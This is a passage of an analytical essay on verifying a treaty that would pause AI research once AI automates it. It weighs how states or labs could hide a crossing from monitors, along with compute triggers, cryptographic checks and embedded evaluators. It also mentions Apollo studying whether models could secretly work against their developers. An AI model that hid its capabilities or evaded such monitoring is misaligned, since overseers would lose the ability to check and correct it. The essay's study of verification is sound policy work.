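Failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show how hard it can be to prove good intentions. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Americans said they would never use the shuttle this way, but they struggled to give the Soviets a way to check. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary inspections could expose sensitive information about American satellites.

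Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and say that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They are extrapolating, because their 24 technologies exclude those that only improve other weapons, as AI often does. Their forecast also concerns military uses of AI, not a research milestone.

A trigger based on research automation might be even harder to monitor, because a laboratory can look much the same before and after it reaches the milestone. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use them instead of whether they have them. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That would be too late for a treaty meant to pause research before anyone gained a decisive lead.

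### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), Daley applied these ideas to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any AI training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Daley is less pessimistic about AI than Vaynman and Volpe because large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can observe. But the same data center may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the military. A monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips and how a leading laboratory organizes its work.

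AI could make this worse by getting more out of the data. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combined them with satellite images and records of hiring and electricity use. A state would also have to consider what its rival might learn from the same data years later with better AI.

Daley thinks these problems could make each other worse. A state afraid of spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves its rival less sure that the state is complying. Politicians in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the first state more afraid of spying.

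He borrows the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's point that science alone can't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Opponents of a wider ban could point out that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the explosion, and assume that this would work as well as possible. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same assumption about every imaginable way of hiding a crossing.

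The INF negotiators reached an agreement by asking for less access, which suggests that governments can escape this loop. But their inspectors could count missiles, and AI progress is not always as visible. Daley chose training runs as his example because they are visible, and he admits that AI systems can gain abilities without a new training run. A laboratory could also cross a research trigger by using existing models more widely, which his monitors might not notice.

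### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Computer scientists have developed a way for one party to check a claim about another's data without seeing the data. Both sides inspect the code that will do the check and agree on what it does. The owner then runs it on the private data, and the other side sees only the result and evidence that the agreed code ran on the right data.

Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that this makes some verification possible today. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each side had data to protect. Such demonstrations depend on technologies such as confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data private while the chip processes it.

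A treaty might use such a method to check a laboratory's research records. The agreed code could estimate how much of the work AI systems had done, then report only whether the laboratory was above or below the trigger. More of the states that hadn't crossed the trigger could then prove it, so refusing to take part would look more suspicious.

Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. Harack says that confidential computing probably suits commercial models, but its designers didn't build it to withstand the United States or China. He proposes a stronger system in which a state's chips would produce a digital fingerprint of their work as they ran. The state would later bring the data behind the fingerprint to a secure data center overseen by both sides. The fingerprint would show whether the data was the original, and the center's computers would check whether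 the work followed the treaty's rules without revealing the data.

Daley wants treaties to require "filterability", meaning monitors can separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state can check what they kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he calls filterability against a state adversary "conjecture".

Verification may not be ready in time. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states couldn't verify rules about computation in data centers today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms will improve rapidly and that treaties will cover sensitive military uses. But even if the work had begun when the report was published in 2025, it would have taken until 2030, two years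 after the date that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated for full automation. For comparison, scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for verifying the later ban on all nuclear tests.

Cryptography also can't fix a badly defined trigger. Governments would still have to agree on how to measure automation, and monitors would need to know that the laboratory's records were complete and accurate. Even perfect verification of declared data centers wouldn't rule out work on hidden chips, which by some estimates could number more than a million.

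### Detection in time, and a response

Detecting that a state has secretly reached the milestone accomplishes little if the discovery comes too late or nobody responds. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this argument about nuclear arms control in a 1961 article titled "After Detection—What?" Governments were paying much more attention to whether they could detect a violation than to what they would do next. A state considering cheating will care about the consequences of being caught, so detection without consequences may not deter it.

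The worked example shows why timing matters. Suppose monitors have a 60% chance of detecting a hidden crossing within a year, and the chance is the same in every month. Their chance of detecting it within the first three months is then only about 20%. A rival that can wait a year after a suspected crossing faces the 7.9% risk in the table, but one that must decide after three months faces a risk of about 14.6%, which is enough to make the same promise worthless in this example.

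Daley says that monitors provide "information, not a warning" if they discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model. The same is true of a research milestone reached in secret.

Governments may also choose not to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, says that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Britain and the United States at first kept quiet about Biopreparat, which fits this claim. The case of the Russian 9M729 missile fits less well, because the United States eventually left the INF Treaty over it.

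Another reason for silence, which Coe and Vaynman take from the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, is that publishing evidence of cheating can make future cheating harder to detect. Publication can also weaken other states' reasons to comply by showing them that someone else is cheating.

If monitors detect 60% of hidden crossings but governments act on only half of those detections, a state that hides a crossing faces a 30% chance of punishment. Detection that leads to no punishment helps the rival more than it deters hiding, because a rival that learns of the crossing can still speed up its own research or strengthen its defenses.

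### How a promise can fail when nobody cheats

Suspicion can do as much damage as a real violation. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that states arm, or go to war to prevent arming, only when one can't see whether the other is arming. If it could see, it could deter the other by threatening certain punishment. Otherwise, it may attack on a suspicion that could be wrong.

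This happened in Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a search would also reveal how his guards protected him. The office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

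Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Grossman's buyers treat a missing label the same way, but Saddam couldn't easily prove his innocence. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that he might be obstructing because he feared for his own safety. The intelligence agencies nonetheless relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002, the year before the United States invaded, that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. Iraq had hidden its programs so well before that the lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them.

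Debs and Monteiro think inspections could never have proved that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman disagree, because American investigators established that it had after the invasion, at modest cost and despite an insurgency. But those investigators worked in an occupied country, and no government would voluntarily give a rival that kind of access. Coe and Vaynman also claim that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, if the inspections hadn't endangered Saddam. That is hard to know, since the United States wanted to remove him anyway.

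Two honest states could get into similar trouble over AI. Suppose neither has crossed, both have promised to declare a crossing, and each has a 20% chance of detecting one that the other hides. Each hears nothing and estimates a 14.6% chance that the other is hiding a crossing. This is above the example's 10% cutoff, so both race ahead as a precaution. Each then sees the other buying chips and restricting access to its laboratories, as a state might after crossing. If this raises each state's starting estimate that the other has crossed from 30% to 50%, the same silence now leaves a 29% chance of a hidden crossing. Both have kept their promises, but their racing has made each more suspicious of the other and brought a real crossing closer.

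## What would make declaring a crossing more attractive than hiding it?

Treaty designers could change what a state gains or loses by hiding a crossing. In the earlier model, a state prefers hiding to complying when the monthly chance of exposure is below g/S, the monthly gain from hiding divided by the penalty. But the state can also refuse openly, so a rule that only makes hiding worse may lead to more refusals without increasing declarations.

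| Rule | What it mainly changes | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties, in small steps | Lowers the gain from hiding and from open refusal | Anthropic's waiting period for new models |
| A visible trigger, such as computing use | Raises the exposure rate | Treaties that count missiles |
| Determination by an outside panel | Raises the exposure rate, if the panel has its own evidence | METR's investigation of Anthropic |
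| Presumption of a crossing | Lowers the gain from silence | The yearly certificate on Pakistan |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Raises the exposure rate | Inspectors living beside missile factories |
| Protected whistleblowing | Raises the exposure rate | Biopreparat's defectors |
| Milder treatment for prompt declaration | Lowers the penalty for confessing | South Korea's disclosure in 2004 |
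| Inspections started by anomalies | Raises the exposure rate | Open Skies observation flights |

### Lighter duties and smaller steps

The heavier the duties, the more a state gains by hiding. Suppose the leader would lose 2.5 units a month under a full pause and 0.5 a month by keeping the secret. Hiding then brings a net gain of 2 a month, as in the earlier example. The penalty for hiding is still 20.

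| Duty after a crossing | Monthly loss from complying | Net gain from hiding | Monthly exposure rate above which declaring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 2.5 | 2 | 10% |
| Half of the research stops | 1.25 | 0.75 | 3.75% |
| Reports and visits only | 0.5 | 0 | Any |

The known secret nuclear and missile programs came to light at a rate of about 1.3% a month. At that rate, a state would declare a crossing only if it gained less than about 0.26 a month by hiding it. Even the half-pause would make hiding more attractive than declaring unless monitoring improved.

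A treaty could phase in its obligations instead of imposing them all at once. Regular reports might begin when AI systems did a quarter of the research, resident inspectors might arrive at half, and the pause might come later. Inspectors would then already be in place when the state had most to gain from hiding a crossing.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced this on 30 November 2026 and called for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Under such a rule, the trigger is a new model, so nobody has to measure how much of the research AI systems do. But a company would have more reason to hide a new model if declaring it meant waiting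 90 days instead of 14.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. It also argues that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic really delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, as it announced, because they never saw the original schedule.

A more serious objection to small steps is that they may never lead to a pause. A government that accepts reports and visitors can still refuse the last step, and it learns from the earlier ones when to start hiding things. Small steps also lack the single clear event that MacAskill wanted politicians to respond to.

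### A trigger that outsiders can see

A treaty could also start its obligations when a laboratory uses more than a set amount of computing power, whatever its AI systems can do. Computing use is a proxy for danger. A state would struggle to hide thousands of chips in a data center that monitors already watch, but it could argue for months about whether AI systems were doing half of the research.

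Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 100 laboratories reach the dangerous level of automation in a given year. Under a capability trigger, which depends on what the AI systems can do, suppose that half of the 30 declare and monitors discover a fifth of the rest in time, so 15 + 3 = 18 laboratories pause. Under a compute trigger, suppose that 24 of the 30 exceed the limit, as do 14 of the 70 laboratories that haven't reached the dangerous level, and that monitors see all of this computing.

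| Trigger | Dangerous cases that lead to a pause (out of 30) | Unnecessary pauses (out of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 18 | 0 |
| Compute | 24 | 14 |
| Compute starts an inspection, and a finding about capability starts the pause | 24 | 1 |

The compute trigger catches six more dangerous cases but adds 14 unnecessary pauses. It is the better choice if missing a dangerous case does more than 14/6, or about 2.3, times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. That assumption is easy to accept if the pause lasts a month, but harder if it lasts a year. Repeated unnecessary pauses would also give states a reason to leave the treaty.

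The combination in the last row looks best, but it depends on good inspectors. Of the 24 laboratories over the limit, 12 declare, and inspectors prove the case against nine of the other 12. Three of the six under the limit also declare. Inspectors wrongly find against one of the other 14 laboratories over the limit. If inspectors could prove only three cases instead of nine, the total would fall to 18, no better than the capability trigger alone.

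A compute trigger also misses more dangerous laboratories as algorithms improve. If only 12 of the 30 dangerous laboratories exceeded the compute limit, this trigger would catch fewer of them than the capability trigger.

A monitor who watched only training compute would have missed the recent acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores. METR, the nonprofit that devised the time horizon, spent 11 weeks investigating the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. Measuring the computing power used to run AI systems might work better, but that total also rises when a product becomes popular.

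### Who decides, and who has to prove it

METR's investigation is also the closest thing so far to an outside panel judging whether a developer has crossed a threshold in AI research. Anthropic's policy sets that threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the condition is met if the company either observes such progress or expects it.

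Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached the line. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

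Five days later, Anthropic declared a crossing. In its stock market filing of 10 November, the company determined that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that this model hadn't met the threshold.

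METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had other reasons to declare. It was about to sell shares to the public, and an earlier version of the filing had warned investors that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Tech Trenches notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A treaty could create a similar risk by making company executives sign regular declarations to their own government, though this would do little if the government also wanted to hide the crossing.

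Declaring also placed a fairly light burden on Anthropic. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to monitor all of its AI development and make its AI harder to steal by the time it reached the line. The declaration didn't start a pause. This fits the argument for lighter duties, but it is only one case, and a company that wanted investors had little reason to hide fast progress.

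A treaty panel would need at least as much access as METR had. Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even with this access, METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The outcome could therefore depend on the panel's standard of proof. A panel that had to be nearly certain of a doubling couldn't have ruled on that evidence, but Cotra concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

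The treaty could copy the forward-looking part of Anthropic's test, which would let a panel act before the dangerous models existed. But a developer can easily claim to expect a slowdown.

Another approach is to presume that a party has crossed unless it shows otherwise. Silence would then start the obligations, so a state would gain nothing by it. The Pressler Amendment's yearly certificate worked a little like this. Presidents kept signing it for years, which suggests that someone independent should judge the proof.

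Few developers may be able to supply such proof. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Under a strict presumption, Anthropic would have failed the test six months before it declared. But METR didn't find that the company was over the line in February, and a treaty that treated weak proof as a crossing would punish innocent laboratories. If the presumption applied only to laboratories above a compute limit, fewer innocent ones would have to prove anything.

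### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A resident evaluator can notice a crossing without waiting for a declaration. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a precedent from arms control. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

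Even a few evaluators could make a hidden crossing much more likely to be exposed. In the earlier calculation, 50 employees who knew about a crossing together had a 5% chance of exposing it within a month. Adding six evaluators who each have a 10% monthly chance of noticing and reporting it would raise that to about 50%.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

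The arrangement with METR is more independent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can still remove some information, including customer data and certain details of model architecture, but UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal.

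These terms are a clear improvement on an older agreement, which still governed a review published five days later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review, though it made no redactions. METR's study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was also separate from the embedded program, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious concern, because rivals may learn how to cross from the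 same evidence that proves a crossing. A treaty panel could examine the evidence in private, though other governments would then have to trust its members.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, describes the agreements the company signed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review the company's tests of model behavior for six weeks, and Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models. Thezvi welcomes the work but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff.

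None of the four assignments is to measure how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, so all four teams could miss a crossing even if they did their jobs well. One of the terms would suit a treaty, though. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

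The main objection to relying on embedded evaluators is that their access can be withdrawn. Both programs are voluntary, which is partly why Amodei now wants a law requiring them. A government could classify the work or send the evaluators away, and their sudden departure would be suspicious but wouldn't prove anything. The evaluators are also private organizations that publish reports, and a foreign government may doubt that they would expose a crossing that Washington wanted to hide. A treaty would probably need evaluators whom the other parties had helped to choose, and the host government would worry much more about what those people might learn.

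### Protecting employees who report

Legal protection for whistleblowers makes a hidden crossing more likely to be exposed, because employees can report it more safely. Biopreparat's defectors took great personal risks to report what they knew. IFP recommends that Congress include whistleblower protection in a law on the transparency of automated AI research.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees may hesitate to speak up. In October 2026, the company fired three people for what a spokesperson called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and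 worried about searches of their personal phones. If he is right about his former colleagues, the firings have lowered the exposure rate, whatever the company's reason was.

A national law would help less if the government knew about the concealment and had classified the work. A treaty could let employees report directly to the panel and require other members to offer them asylum, but many governments would see that as encouraging espionage.

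### Penalties that discourage confession

A harsh penalty makes a state less willing to start hiding, but it can also discourage a state that is already hiding from confessing. Suppose a government began hiding a crossing when the chance of exposure was 5% a month. Then an employee who knows the secret resigns, and the chance rises to 20%. With a year left and the earlier gain of 2 a month and penalty of 20, continued hiding is worth −9.1. If the treaty imposes the full penalty on a state that confesses, confession is worth −20, so the government stays silent.

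Doubling the penalty to 40 makes silence worth −27.3 and confession −40. The advantage of silence grows from 10.9 to 12.7 because silence leaves some chance of escaping the penalty, and that chance is worth more when the penalty is larger. At 5% a month, the larger penalty would have removed the expected gain from hiding at the beginning, but it doesn't help a state that is already hiding to stop.

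A lower penalty for confession would make declaring a crossing more attractive. If the penalty were only 5, the government would do better to confess in either case. The IAEA treated South Korea roughly this way. After the country disclosed its secret enrichment in 2004, the agency's board expressed serious concern but didn't refer South Korea to the Security Council, as it later did with Iran.

If the treaty offers leniency, a state could hide while it felt safe and confess when investigators got close. The treaty could reduce the leniency each month and end it once an inspection began, but a government that missed the deadline would again have nothing to gain by confessing. The treaty could instead lengthen the pause by the time the state spent hiding. That would take back part of the lead and still allow a late confession, though six extra months of pause might be too much for any government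 to accept.

Neither approach deals with open refusal. The other parties would also have to agree in advance on how to respond to it, perhaps by withholding chipmaking equipment.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

Under many arms control treaties, one state has to accuse another before inspectors can visit a suspicious site. Governments may be reluctant to do this, for the same reasons they avoid finding that an ally has broken a rule. An AI treaty could instead trigger inspections automatically when monitoring data looked abnormal, for example when a data center's power use didn't match its declared work.

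Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose this after studying a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The database is at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research center at Uppsala University in Sweden. The first layer of their plan is continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. The second is inspections, either in response to anomalies or requests or as routine visits to the largest sites.

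They argue that states don't use formal challenge inspections against violators with a great-power patron, but their article gives no data for this claim. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such inspections since 1997, and no member requested one against any state in the first 25 years, so patrons can't be the whole explanation. Governments may also fear that a search that found nothing would clear a guilty state, or that the target would demand an inspection in return.

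Existing treaties give the proposal some indirect support. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), which counts 31 agreements in the same database, finds that international institutions carry out nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms but only 21% of all mechanisms. Negotiators seem to prefer a neutral body for the most confrontational inspections. These figures describe treaty provisions, though, and don't measure how well they work.

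*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) uses the database to score the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The scoring gives extra weight to the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's whole life cycle. START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scores highest at 58.69, followed by the INF Treaty at 53.74, while the Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory, scores 36.47, above the average for agreements on the most dangerous weapons, because of its automatic triggers and deep access.

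Wan and colleagues conclude that access and automatic triggers deserve priority because they determine whether verification can work when cheating is most likely. Their score, whose weights they chose themselves, measures how thorough a treaty's rules are, not how much cheating the rules prevented. They also find that multilateral treaties have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. For AI, they expect states to accept reporting duties and triggers more readily than deep access to systems and training data.

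The database contains seven bans on concealment from national technical means, such as covering a missile site to block satellites, and ten clauses that forbid interference with those means. All of them are in bilateral treaties, so a concealment ban in a multilateral AI treaty would be new. It could be useful because the other parties would have to prove only that a state had hidden something, not that it had crossed. But a state hiding a crossing at a known laboratory may have nothing it needs to hide from satellites, so the ban would have to extend to research records and test results, which satellites can't see.

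Automatic inspections would also produce false alarms. A visit does less harm than a formal accusation, so states could tolerate more false alarms, but each visit would expose some military or commercial secrets. The inspectorate would need AI experts to interpret its findings, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectors would also have to revise their methods constantly, since AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. If the state has a powerful patron, other governments may be as reluctant to act on the inspectors' report as they would have been to request the inspection.
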